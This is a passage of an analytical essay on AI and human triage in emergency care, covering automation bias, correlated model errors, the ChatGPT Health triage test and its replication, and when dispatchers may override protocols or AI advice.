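A later check can recover many errors. *Accuracy of Emergency Medical Services Dispatcher and Crew Diagnosis of Stroke*, a study from Philadelphia, included 400 patients with a confirmed stroke or a brief, stroke-like attack. Dispatchers and crews both recognised 143 of them, dispatchers alone 90, crews alone 87, and nobody the remaining 80. The crews caught about half of the patients the dispatchers had missed. If the two judgements had been independent, both would have missed about 71 patients, so the dispatchers' errors seem to have carried over to the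 crews only slightly. Acting on either person's suspicion would have caught 80% of the patients, but only about half of the suspected cases would have been real.

Labels from an AI can influence people much more strongly. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. At those rates, a service that relies on a person to confirm the AI's category would catch few errors.

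Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). When an AI falsely marked a bulging artery on a brain scan, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. The study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence that experts are immune.

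People may rely less on an AI's label if they have to commit to their own answer first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians, most of them specialists, answer questions about skin disease before seeing the AI's answer and its sources. The physicians then corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

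The sources made a large difference when the physician was right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support the AI's, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The overall gain is convincing for quiz questions, where every error counts the same. In triage, changing answers would do net harm if each abandoned right answer caused more than about five times the harm that each correction prevented.

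### The same error at every site

The expected loss is the same whether a hundred hospitals share one model or use a hundred different models with the same error rates, because the formula adds up the losses from individual cases. Sharing a model matters when a patient seeks a second opinion, and when errors at several hospitals increase demand for the same beds or ambulances.

Suppose a model at one hospital assigns a patient too low a level, and the patient goes to another hospital. If the second hospital uses the same model and gives it the same facts, it will probably repeat the error, though a different model might classify the patient correctly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises earlier work on this problem, including a study by Bommasani and colleagues that measured how often systems built from shared components reject the same people.

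Buying a system from a different company may not help much. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult cases from real patients. All seven failed the same 11 cases, and on one hip X-ray all seven missed the same hidden second fracture. Pairs of systems agreed on passing or failing a case 74.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% expected if their failures were independent. *ClinEdge* concludes that "asking a second vendor is not really a second opinion." But some cases are hard for everyone, and human specialists would probably fail together on those too. The identical wrong plans are more troubling, since six of the seven systems chose the same operation for a patient who should not have had surgery.

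*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern across hundreds of models on general test questions. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. As models improve, a second model may therefore catch a smaller share of the first one's remaining errors.

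Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics exaggerate the danger of sharing one algorithm. Their main example is hiring. If every firm ranks applicants the same way, the first firm takes the top candidate, the second takes the runner-up, and so on. The number of people left without a job depends on the number of jobs, so it is the same as if each firm used its own algorithm.

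This argument applies less well to triage. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, an applicant would have a better chance with several different algorithms than with one shared algorithm. Triage is closer to that case, because a hospital can put any number of patients at level 2. Beds are limited, as jobs are, but a patient at level 4 is not in the queue for one. Their other points apply better to triage. Faults in one shared algorithm may be easier to find than faults spread over many. A single system that combines several different algorithms can also do at least as well as using them separately, if such a system can be built.

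Errors that happen together can also do more harm than the same number spread out. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) models farms that follow the same mistaken advice, with costs that rise as the square of the total error. The same reasoning applies to a specialist unit that serves ten hospitals. Suppose each hospital has a 10% chance on any day of sending the unit 10 patients who do not need it. The unit receives an average of 10 such patients a day, whether or not the hospitals share a model. But if they share one and always err together, all 100 arrive on the same day. If the harm each day equals the square of the number of such patients, it averages 190 when the hospitals err independently and 1,000 when they err together.

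Both calculations are theoretical. Real hospitals treat different patients, so even a shared model would rarely fail at all of them on the same day. The most likely exception is an event that affects them all, such as an outbreak of a disease missing from the model's training data.

### False alarms that delay other cases

The formula includes only the harm to the patient who gets the response, but false alarms also cause delays for other patients. These delays raised the threshold in the previous section, and they can also change which classifier is better. In the example with separate responses, classifier B sends 760 more emergency responses than A (1,330 versus 570). B's advantage of 1,560 units disappears if each extra response does about 2 units of harm to other patients, as urgent responses did in the previous section's example. B is therefore better when ambulances are plentiful but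 may be worse on a busy night.

Over-triage plausibly delays help for serious cases, but direct evidence from dispatch is scarce. *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers*, a Finnish study, warns that crews on needless urgent calls may be unable to answer critical ones. Dami and colleagues say that over-triage causes shortages of ambulances for serious cases, and *A classification model for the telephonic triage of low acuity abdominal complaints* (2026) says that it lengthens response times in South Africa. All three state this as background, without measuring how many patients waited or for how long. An ambulance service could use its own records to check, for each late arrival at a serious case, whether the nearest crew was on a call that turned out to be minor.

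### Responses that change the training data

Developers often retrain a model on the outcomes of past cases, but the model's own categories helped to produce those outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this an outcome feedback loop and gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will die. A high predicted risk may prompt doctors to act, and if the patient survives, the prediction looks wrong in the record.

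Suppose 12% of a certain group of patients would deteriorate with the ordinary response, but only 3% would with the urgent one. A model correctly gives them the urgent response. When developers retrain it on the results, it learns that these patients have a 3% risk. That is below the 4.8% threshold for urgent treatment, which treats a missed deterioration as 20 times as bad as an unnecessary urgent response. The new model therefore gives them the ordinary response, and 12% of them deteriorate. The next round of training would reveal the mistake, but only after patients had been harmed.

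An error can also go unnoticed because the response it leads to affects the records used to check it. In the veterans' hospitals, doctors diagnosed lung clots in the emergency department about a third as often when the triage note mentioned heart failure, although the 30-day rates of clots were similar. A model trained on the emergency department's diagnoses would learn that these patients have a low risk of clots. If doctors followed its advice, they would test even fewer of them, and the next set of records would seem to confirm the low risk.

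Sax and colleagues found a similar distortion in their study of the three dangerous conditions. Their rules labelled 118 patients as over-triaged, but two of the researchers read a sample of the records and agreed with fewer than half of those labels. Many of the patients were correctly assigned to level 1 but moved out of the emergency department so quickly that they received no critical treatment there. Some were heart-attack patients whom the ambulance crew had already diagnosed. The researchers excluded the group, but a developer who used the same rules to label training data without checking the records would train a model to assign such patients to a lower level.

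These two examples show that responses distort the records, but nobody in either study trained a model on those records. The full loop, in which a triage model gets worse by learning from its own effects, is still theoretical. Developers can reduce the risk by recording which response each patient received and by using outcomes that depend less on the first label, such as diagnoses within 30 days.

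## Forcing an AI's judgement into one category

A response table needs exactly one category for each case, but a language model often gives a graded or conditional answer. For example, it may advise a diabetic man who is thirsty and slightly sick to test his ketones (acids that build up when the body runs short of insulin), go to the emergency department if they are high, and otherwise see a doctor that day. Designers can tell the model to pick one category itself, or have a person or a second program pick one based on the model's advice. Either step can lead to the wrong response even when the model has assessed the patient well.

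### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that began two days later at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each with one version that gave only symptoms and history and another that could also include test results, vital signs and examination findings. They ran these 60 versions under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or relatives played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

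Every prompt told ChatGPT Health to write a short explanation, choose one letter from A to D and state its confidence. If it would normally ask questions first, it had to choose anyway. Three physicians had set the correct levels. They settled on a single level for half the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest. These are the results for the vignettes with a single correct level:

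| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The widely reported 52% under-triage rate for emergencies is based on only four vignettes, with two versions each of a case of worsening asthma and a case of diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of ketones. ChatGPT Health chose C instead of D in 33 of the 64 responses, and 28 of those 33 were for asthma. In the asthma case, it under-triaged 13 of 16 responses when the prompt included test results and 15 of 16 when it did not. In the DKA case, it under-triaged 5 of 16 with test results and 0 of 16 without them.

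The researchers later added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would lower the under-triage rate to 17%, although OpenAI may have changed the model between the tests. The rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers include.

Remarks from friends or relatives had no significant effect on under-triage in the clear urgent and emergency cases. In the cases with two acceptable levels, they raised the share of responses that differed from the model's usual level from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 40 responses that differed, 21 recommended less urgent care, so the remarks may have reduced the answers' stability more than their caution. Three of the 480 responses in these cases fell below both acceptable levels. However, a move from D to C can count as correct in the test and still lead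 to a different response from a response table.

### When the explanation and the label conflict

The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high and peak flow, a measure of how fast someone can breathe out, was well below its usual level. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that ChatGPT Health described the carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and chose C. It also chose C in most of its five DKA misses, even though it named the condition in its explanation. The researchers regard even mild DKA as an emergency.

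Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) accurately describes the asthma case as one where ChatGPT Health identified a danger but still advised waiting. The tool did not quite contradict itself, because it gave reasons for discounting the danger and chose a label that fitted those reasons.

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues found a similar pattern. The chatbots assigned too low an urgency level in 23 of 415 responses to psychiatric emergencies, each time choosing assessment within 24–48 hours. In these cases they often recognised that the patient was deteriorating severely, but justified the delay by the absence of a classic warning sign such as active suicidal intent.

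A fixed response can also fail when the triage label is unaffected, so a hospital that checks only the labels would miss the fault. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs people in crisis to a suicide helpline. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when no test results were given and in none of the 16 when normal results were included, although the triage outcome was the same. Across 14 such vignettes, the banner appeared for only four, and less reliably for patients who had thought of a method than for one who had not.

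### Objections and replies

One of the journal's reviewers argued that real patients do not write such prompts or demand a single letter, and suggested letting the model answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had chosen the format because it made the results reproducible and left less room for interpretation afterwards. They acknowledged that they had tried no other wording and added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. They also argued that complete, well-organised vignettes are easier than real messages, so the model was unlikely to perform better in actual use.

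The reviewer also thought four emergency vignettes were too few to support the paper's main claim. The researchers replied that the failures were unambiguous and could harm patients, and they added the textbook emergencies. In the final version, they acknowledged that nobody had tested whether the failure extends to other acute conditions. They also agreed that the 960 responses were not 960 independent cases.

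OpenAI objected to the format too. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), the company said it had built the product for conversations with follow-up questions and that only a limited number of people could use it so far.

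The evidence from conversations is not reassuring, although follow-up questions could well improve the advice. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes an Oxford study in which participants discussed invented medical scenarios with chatbots. Only 43% then made the right decision about what to do next. The chatbot advised emergency care for one participant who mentioned "the worst headache I've ever had", but recommended aspirin and staying at home when another described the same condition less vividly. OpenAI responded that the researchers had used an older version and that it had since addressed some of the concerns.

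### What changed with the format

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the evaluation format affects triage results. They tested other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region.

For one experiment, they used language models to write 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction. Five models averaged 63.6% accuracy in the forced format and 70.1% when they replied freely to patient-style messages. The researchers then took an asthma case, kept the patient's details the same and changed only the form of the answer:

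| Model | Chose the emergency label | Advised emergency care in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

A response table based on Gemini 3.1 Pro's letter answers would have sent none of these patients to the emergency department, while a nurse reading its free-text answers would have sent all of them.

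The larger experiment used Mount Sinai's 60 vignettes without the relatives' remarks or barriers to care. Six models answered each vignette in four formats. The researchers presented the same medical facts in either the original wording or a rewrite in a patient's voice, and asked for either a letter or free text. Two language models then converted the free-text answers into letters.

| Wording | Answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
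|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than 6 points, while emergency under-triage ranged from 17% to 50%. Asking for free text instead of a letter more than doubled the rate of emergency under-triage, even with the same patient message.

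Most of this increase seems to come from converting the text into letters. In the patient's-voice format, every free-text answer that counted as under-triage advised the patient to be seen the same day. The scale has no same-day level (C means within 24–48 hours and D means now), and the judges rounded down to C. The judges did not always agree. For the original wording with free text, the published counts imply that one judge put 11 of the 24 emergency answers below D and the other put only 6 there.

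Many answers were also conditional plans. By a keyword count, 60% of the free-text replies to patient-style messages made urgent care depend on something the model did not yet know, such as a glucose reading, and 37% asked the patient a question.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Free text raised accuracy by 6.4 points on the 17 new scenarios but lowered it by 3.1 points on Mount Sinai's vignettes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons:

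- **The cases differed.** The new scenarios were written from scratch, and some of their patient-style messages left out measurements. On Mount Sinai's vignettes, the researchers kept every fact.
- **More than one thing changed.** With the new scenarios, the free-text condition also removed the background instructions that the models had received in the forced format. With Mount Sinai's vignettes, the researchers could compare the effects of wording and answer format separately.
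- **Judges had to convert the free text.** The researchers consider this the most important reason, because a detailed answer loses information when someone squeezes it onto a four-point scale.

The third reason is incomplete, because language models also judged the free-text answers to the new scenarios. The conversion probably causes more errors when a case is borderline. In the new DKA scenario, the patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing fast, so a model could advise emergency care without conditions. The patient in Mount Sinai's DKA scenario had mild nausea and could sip water, so a conditional answer is more likely, and that is harder to convert.

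### Is the model or the format at fault?

The replication shows that 52% is not a stable error rate for AI triage, but the forced-choice format alone cannot explain ChatGPT Health's error in the asthma case. With the original prompt and the patient's test results, ChatGPT Health chose C, while the six other models, given the same forced choice, chose D in all 12 of their responses. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, another medical AI tool, under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies on the same benchmark.

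The correct label is also in dispute. The clinician who checked the replication did not think the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department immediately. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite asthma guidelines and treat the raised carbon dioxide and low peak flow as signs of impending respiratory failure. Their case is stronger for the version that includes those results. In the version without them, all six models sometimes or always recommended less urgent care than D in free text, and the dispute over the correct label may explain part of that.

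The replication also cannot fully separate the models' advice from how it was scored. The models wrote a new answer in each format, so asking for a letter may have changed the recommendation itself. The emergency rates still come from only four vignettes.

Free text does not always raise measured under-triage. In the psychiatric study, the 15 chatbots recognised 94.4% of emergencies when they chose a letter and 96.2% when they wrote one sentence that included the timing of any assessment. The format may have mattered less because a one-sentence answer leaves little room for conditions.

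*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect inside three small open models. Answering with a letter instead of free text lowered accuracy in one, Gemma 3 4B, but raised it in a larger version of the same model. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect emergencies from each model's internal activity. It separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly while the models processed the patient's description, but less well when they chose a letter. In Qwen3-8B, the classifier did no better than chance at that later point, yet the model was at least as accurate with letters as in free text. The classifier may therefore have missed information that the model was still using.

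### What the table should receive

A service should test the exact label that its response table will receive, using the same prompt and software as the live system. If doctors approve a model based on its free-text advice, but the live system has it choose a lettered option, they have tested a different classifier. The order of the options can also matter. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose from 55.0% to an average of 69.8% when the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which level.

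An instruction that helps one model can make another less accurate. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tried a long prompt that told models to reason like a frontline clinician and separate seriousness from urgency. With this prompt, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 66.7%, compared with 81.7% when it only chose a letter. Each long-prompt result comes from a single run.

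The software that extracts the label also needs testing. An early version of the same team's program misread formatting marks, which made some models seem to over-triage. In the psychiatric study, the program failed to find a letter in nine responses that contained one. A live system needs a safe default for such cases so that the patient still gets a response.

The service can also check the model's explanation for conditions that always require an emergency response, and hold back any lower label when it finds one. This would have caught at least four of ChatGPT Health's five DKA misses, because the explanations in those cases mentioned DKA. It would work better than asking whether the explanation supports the label, which would miss many errors because ChatGPT Health gave reasons for waiting. Asthma would need a more detailed rule, because most attacks are not emergencies. The check would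 also need to ignore dangers that the model mentions only to rule them out.

Conditional answers need their own rule. Suppose the model advises the diabetic man to be seen today, but to go to the emergency department if his ketones are high or he cannot test them. Treating all such answers as C produced the 50% under-triage in the replication. Treating all same-day advice as D would have removed all those misses, but it would also send people to the emergency department who could safely see a doctor that afternoon. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, classifying the advice as D is right when more than about 1 in 21 patients who receive it need emergency care.

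It is often better to get the missing fact before choosing a category. Ambulance dispatchers already ask scripted questions before they assign a code. A response table for an AI could include an "information needed" category that specifies the question to ask, a time limit, and a response for each possible answer. If the man cannot test his ketones or does not reply in time, he gets the emergency response. If even a few minutes' delay could be dangerous, the urgent response should start while the system asks.

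Models do not reliably choose to ask for more information on their own. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on patient messages that revealed information in stages. When the right step was to ask for more information, the models made that their main recommendation only 19.0% of the time, or 33.5% with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. More often, they recommended a non-urgent appointment. When asked about dizziness with no other details, ChatGPT-5.5 gave self-care advice and a long list of emergency warnings before asking its questions.

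Scoring only the final answer would hide much of this problem. With the short instruction, the models averaged 73.9% accuracy once they had all the information, but got every stage of a case right only 34.9% of the time. Hua and colleagues gave the models the patient's accumulated messages, not a real conversation. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues want tests in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers, and *SIM-UT* (2026) uses simulated users to test health chatbots over several turns. A service that adds an "information needed" category would need such a test, because the response now depends on how the system uses the patient's reply.

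## Fixed protocols and the right to depart from them

An "information needed" category makes a response table more flexible, but only in ways its authors planned. Sometimes a dispatcher or nurse notices that the listed response is wrong for a particular patient and the table has no alternative. A protocol is rigid to the extent that staff are not allowed to change the response in such cases.

### Strict labels and rigid responses

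A service can assign labels by strict rules and still allow the response to change. In California's Inland Counties, which use the scripted MPDS codes, ICEMA sets a minimum response for each code, but the dispatch centre can later upgrade or cancel that response, and crews must comply with the change.

Norway does nearly the reverse. Its dispatchers use the Norwegian Index for Medical Emergency Assistance, a set of cards that list criteria for each kind of complaint, from most to least urgent. They rely on their medical knowledge to decide which criterion the caller meets. Once they confirm one, the attached response follows automatically, as Ellensen, Wisborg and colleagues (2016) explain in *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval*.

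A service that lets an AI assign the label still has to decide how rigid the response will be. It can also restrict departures more in one direction than the other, as the MPDS textbook does by restricting sending less help more tightly than sending more.

### The case for each

Fixed responses are fast because nobody has to debate what to send. They also treat people equally, because two callers who give the same answers get the same kind of ambulance, even if one of them argues better. Errors are easier to trace, since a reviewer can compare the call recording with the code and the code with the response table. After an override, the reviewer also has to work out the dispatcher's reasoning.

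Fixed responses also depend less on individual skill, which matters because many services cannot staff every desk with a nurse. In a simulation by Torlén, Kurland and colleagues (2017), *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy*, only eight of the 53 Swedish call-takers were nurses.

The case for discretion is that no table can cover every combination of facts. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, report a Swedish trial called MADLAD and list facts that can decide who should get an ambulance first. One patient may be outdoors and at risk of hypothermia, another may already have healthcare staff with them, and a third may live close to the only free ambulance. A symptom-based code usually includes none of this. Information can also arrive late, as when a caller rings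 back to report that the pain has spread. If the same problem recurs, the service should correct the table, but that does not help the patient already waiting.

### Two ways to fail

Dekker (2003) argues in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* that people who work with procedures can fail either by following a rule that no longer fits the situation or by departing from it and making things worse. They may be blamed for inflexibility in the first case and for breaking the rules in the second.

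Dekker's example is an airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. After the crew noticed a burning smell and then smoke, the co-pilot wanted to descend rapidly and dump fuel early. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on going through the checklists for smoke and fire, and delayed the decision about fuel. The fire spread, the aircraft became uncontrollable, and all 229 people on board died. In hindsight, the checklists took time the crew did not have, but the pilots did not know how serious the fire was, and a faster descent might not have saved anyone.

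According to Dekker, pressure to comply does not solve this problem because it makes people demand more evidence before they depart from a rule. They make fewer bad departures but more often follow rules that do not fit the situation. This resembles the trade-off between over-triage and under-triage, except that the threshold applies to the decision to override a rule.

Dekker recommends that organisations study why practice differs from the written procedure and train people to judge when to adapt. His evidence from accidents and field studies shows that people sometimes fail to adapt and sometimes adapt badly, but not how often either happens. He points out that the case for strict compliance has a similar weakness, because investigators often find that people broke rules before an accident, but people may break rules just as often when nothing goes wrong.

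### How closely dispatchers follow their protocols

Ellensen and colleagues listened to 299 recorded calls that dispatchers at seven Norwegian centres had classed as acute or urgent. They scored the dispatcher on each call, giving one point for confirming the location within a minute, one for confirming within a minute whether the patient was conscious, and one for skipping no more than one of the criteria above the one chosen. The average score was 80% of the maximum, but only 54% of calls earned all three points.

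Dispatchers who skipped criteria took longer to send an ambulance:

| Criteria skipped | Share of calls | Median time to dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 2 min 17 s |
| One | 11% | 2 min 39 s |
| Two or more | 25% | 3 min 48 s |

Ellensen and colleagues conclude that failing to use the criteria as intended delays ambulances, which may be true, but their figures do not establish it. Adherence was higher for acute calls than for urgent ones, and acute calls got an ambulance about two minutes sooner. Because the most urgent criteria are at the top of each card, a dispatcher who picks one has few others to skip. The comparison did not adjust for urgency, and the study did not check whether patients got the right response.

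People who are allowed to depart from a protocol do not always do so. For *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* (2024), Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues interviewed 15 dispatchers in Oslo who used the same Norwegian Index. The Index is meant to support dispatchers' judgement, but many followed it strictly and sent ambulances they thought unnecessary. They said the protocol protected them if someone complained. One recalled a supervisor saying that "you don't get any credit for not dispatching an ambulance." They also seldom learned what had been wrong with a patient, so they had little chance to check their own judgement. The dispatchers were volunteers from one busy centre, and other centres may differ.

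The Swedish simulation shows how much the protocol itself can matter. Trained actors played callers in 26 scenarios based on real calls. The call-takers handled half of the scenarios with Medical Index, the three-level protocol they used at work, and half with RETTS-A, a four-level prototype. An expert panel had set the correct level for each scenario under both protocols. The last column below treats the prototype's top two levels as one:

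| | Medical Index | RETTS-A | RETTS-A, top two levels merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-priority calls recognised | 82.6% | 54.0% | 78.9% |
| Correct level | 55% | 48% | 66% |
| Under-triage | 6.3% | 23.4% | – |
| Over-triage | 37.9% | 28.6% | – |

If all errors of the same kind are equally harmful, Medical Index does less harm than RETTS-A as long as an under-triage is at least about half as bad as an over-triage, and nearly everyone would accept that it is. But the comparison was unfair to RETTS-A, because none of the call-takers had worked with it before and they had only some reading material and a half-hour session to prepare. The merged column suggests that many of the missed top-priority calls were rated only one level too low. The harm from those errors depends on how much the responses to the two levels differ.

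The result is therefore weak evidence that four levels are worse than three. It also cannot show whether more discretion would have helped, because Torlén and colleagues had no detailed data on how closely each call-taker followed either protocol.

### Too much trust in an AI, or too little

When an AI proposes the category, people can follow it too often or too seldom. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice.

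The radiologists who accepted false suggestions about mammograms made errors of commission. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals with a similar result. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were unaided. According to the review, explanations do not reliably prevent this and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

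There is also evidence of under-reliance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Some physicians may have rejected good answers, but others may have asked the model poor questions. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), other recent work suggests that physicians benefit more from AI when they are also trained to use it.

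### Alerts for cardiac arrest in Copenhagen

The cardiac-arrest detector in Copenhagen recalculated the probability of an arrest every second during a call. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) randomised 5,242 calls in which the model flagged a suspected arrest. In about half, the dispatcher saw an alert on screen and could act on it or ignore it. In the rest, the system suppressed the alert.

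The main analysis covered 654 calls about confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that chance could explain. They were no faster with alerts either.

Dispatchers would have recognised 22 more arrests if they had heeded every alert they saw, but this does not necessarily mean they ignored good advice. The main analysis included only calls in which the model had suspected an arrest and the patient really had one, so heeding every alert would have scored 100% on those calls however many false alarms the model raised on others. About 82% of the alerts were false, and the dispatchers did not know which were real.

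Blomberg and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, including the suppressed ones. They would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full cardiac-arrest responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. By the threshold rule, acting on every alert is worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an unnecessary full response. Missing an arrest may well be that much worse, because a dispatcher who recognises one can tell the caller to start chest compressions at once. But each full response also takes up an ambulance and a vehicle carrying a physician.

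The trial had little chance of finding a benefit. The researchers chose its size to detect a 10-point improvement, but dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5% of the arrests, so an improvement that large was impossible. The published counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7.

### One ambulance and several patients

MADLAD tested advice on a different decision, namely which low-priority patient should get an ambulance first. Dispatchers in two Swedish regions often had several such patients waiting when an ambulance became free. They selected the patients on a screen, and software randomly marked or did not mark the one with the highest risk score. A model calculated the score from the caller's answers and the nurse's notes. Either way, the dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and chose a patient. No patient's priority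 label changed, so the AI affected only who got the first ambulance.

Spangler and colleagues counted a choice as correct if that patient had the highest National Early Warning Score, or tied for it. The score adds up points for abnormal vital signs, such as pulse, breathing rate and temperature, and it usually came from the crew's first measurements. The last column is an estimate made after the trial:

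| | No advice | Advice | If dispatchers had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations | 585 | 660 | 660 |
| Ambulance went to the tool's choice | 54.0% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Correct choice | 62.5% | 68.3% | 72.2% |

Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time, so neither the dispatchers nor the tool did very well. But the tool seems to have saved time. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with advice and 202 seconds without.

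The improvement in accuracy is only just significant, with an odds ratio of 1.28 and a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.63. Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that changing the random seed used to fill in missing vital signs can make it non-significant. They ended the trial at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because the results had to go into a doctoral thesis. The two groups also differ in size, possibly because some dispatchers who got no advice tried again.

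### Advice on triage levels

Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025) studied AI advice in the same three American emergency departments where patients' stays became shorter after the software was introduced. As Levin and colleagues describe it, the software estimates each patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery is above a set threshold, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation and an explanation within seconds, and is free to choose another level. The final level largely determines the patient's early care.

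After nurses began using the software, the share of patients at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The published figures also imply that the share at levels 1 and 2 fell from 27.3% to 24.9%. These results combine patients for whom the nurse accepted the software's recommendation with those for whom the nurse overrode it, so they cannot show whether the overrides did good or harm.

### Do these results count against overrides?

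MADLAD provides the best evidence for making people follow the tool. The argument needs four premises:

1. When dispatchers and the tool disagreed, the tool was right more often.
2. Dispatchers could not tell which of its suggestions were wrong.
3. The patient with the highest early warning score was the one who most needed the ambulance.
4. The situations in the trial were like those in which a service would want to allow overrides.

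The tool was probably right more often than the dispatchers who overrode it. They did so in 19.1% of situations, or about 126. Following the tool in those situations would have raised overall accuracy by 3.9 points, so its choices there must have been correct about 20 points more often than theirs. The analysis was post hoc, but it is better than most estimates of what would have happened otherwise, because the researchers had vital signs for nearly all the patients, including those who had to wait. But some of those patients may have got worse while waiting, which would make the tool look right after an override.

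Many overrides can still be right when the tool has a 20-point lead. If each of these situations had involved two patients with different scores, the tool would have been right in about 76 of them and the dispatcher in about 50. A ban on overrides would have prevented about 76 wrong choices, but also about 50 right ones.

Some evidence also supports the premise that dispatchers could not tell which suggestions were wrong. Dispatchers without advice chose a different patient from the tool in 46% of situations. If the tool would also have been right in 72.2% of the situations handled without advice, its lead over dispatchers in those disagreements was about 21 percentage points, almost the same as in the overrides. If dispatchers who saw the advice had overridden it only with good reason, the lead should have been smaller in the overrides.

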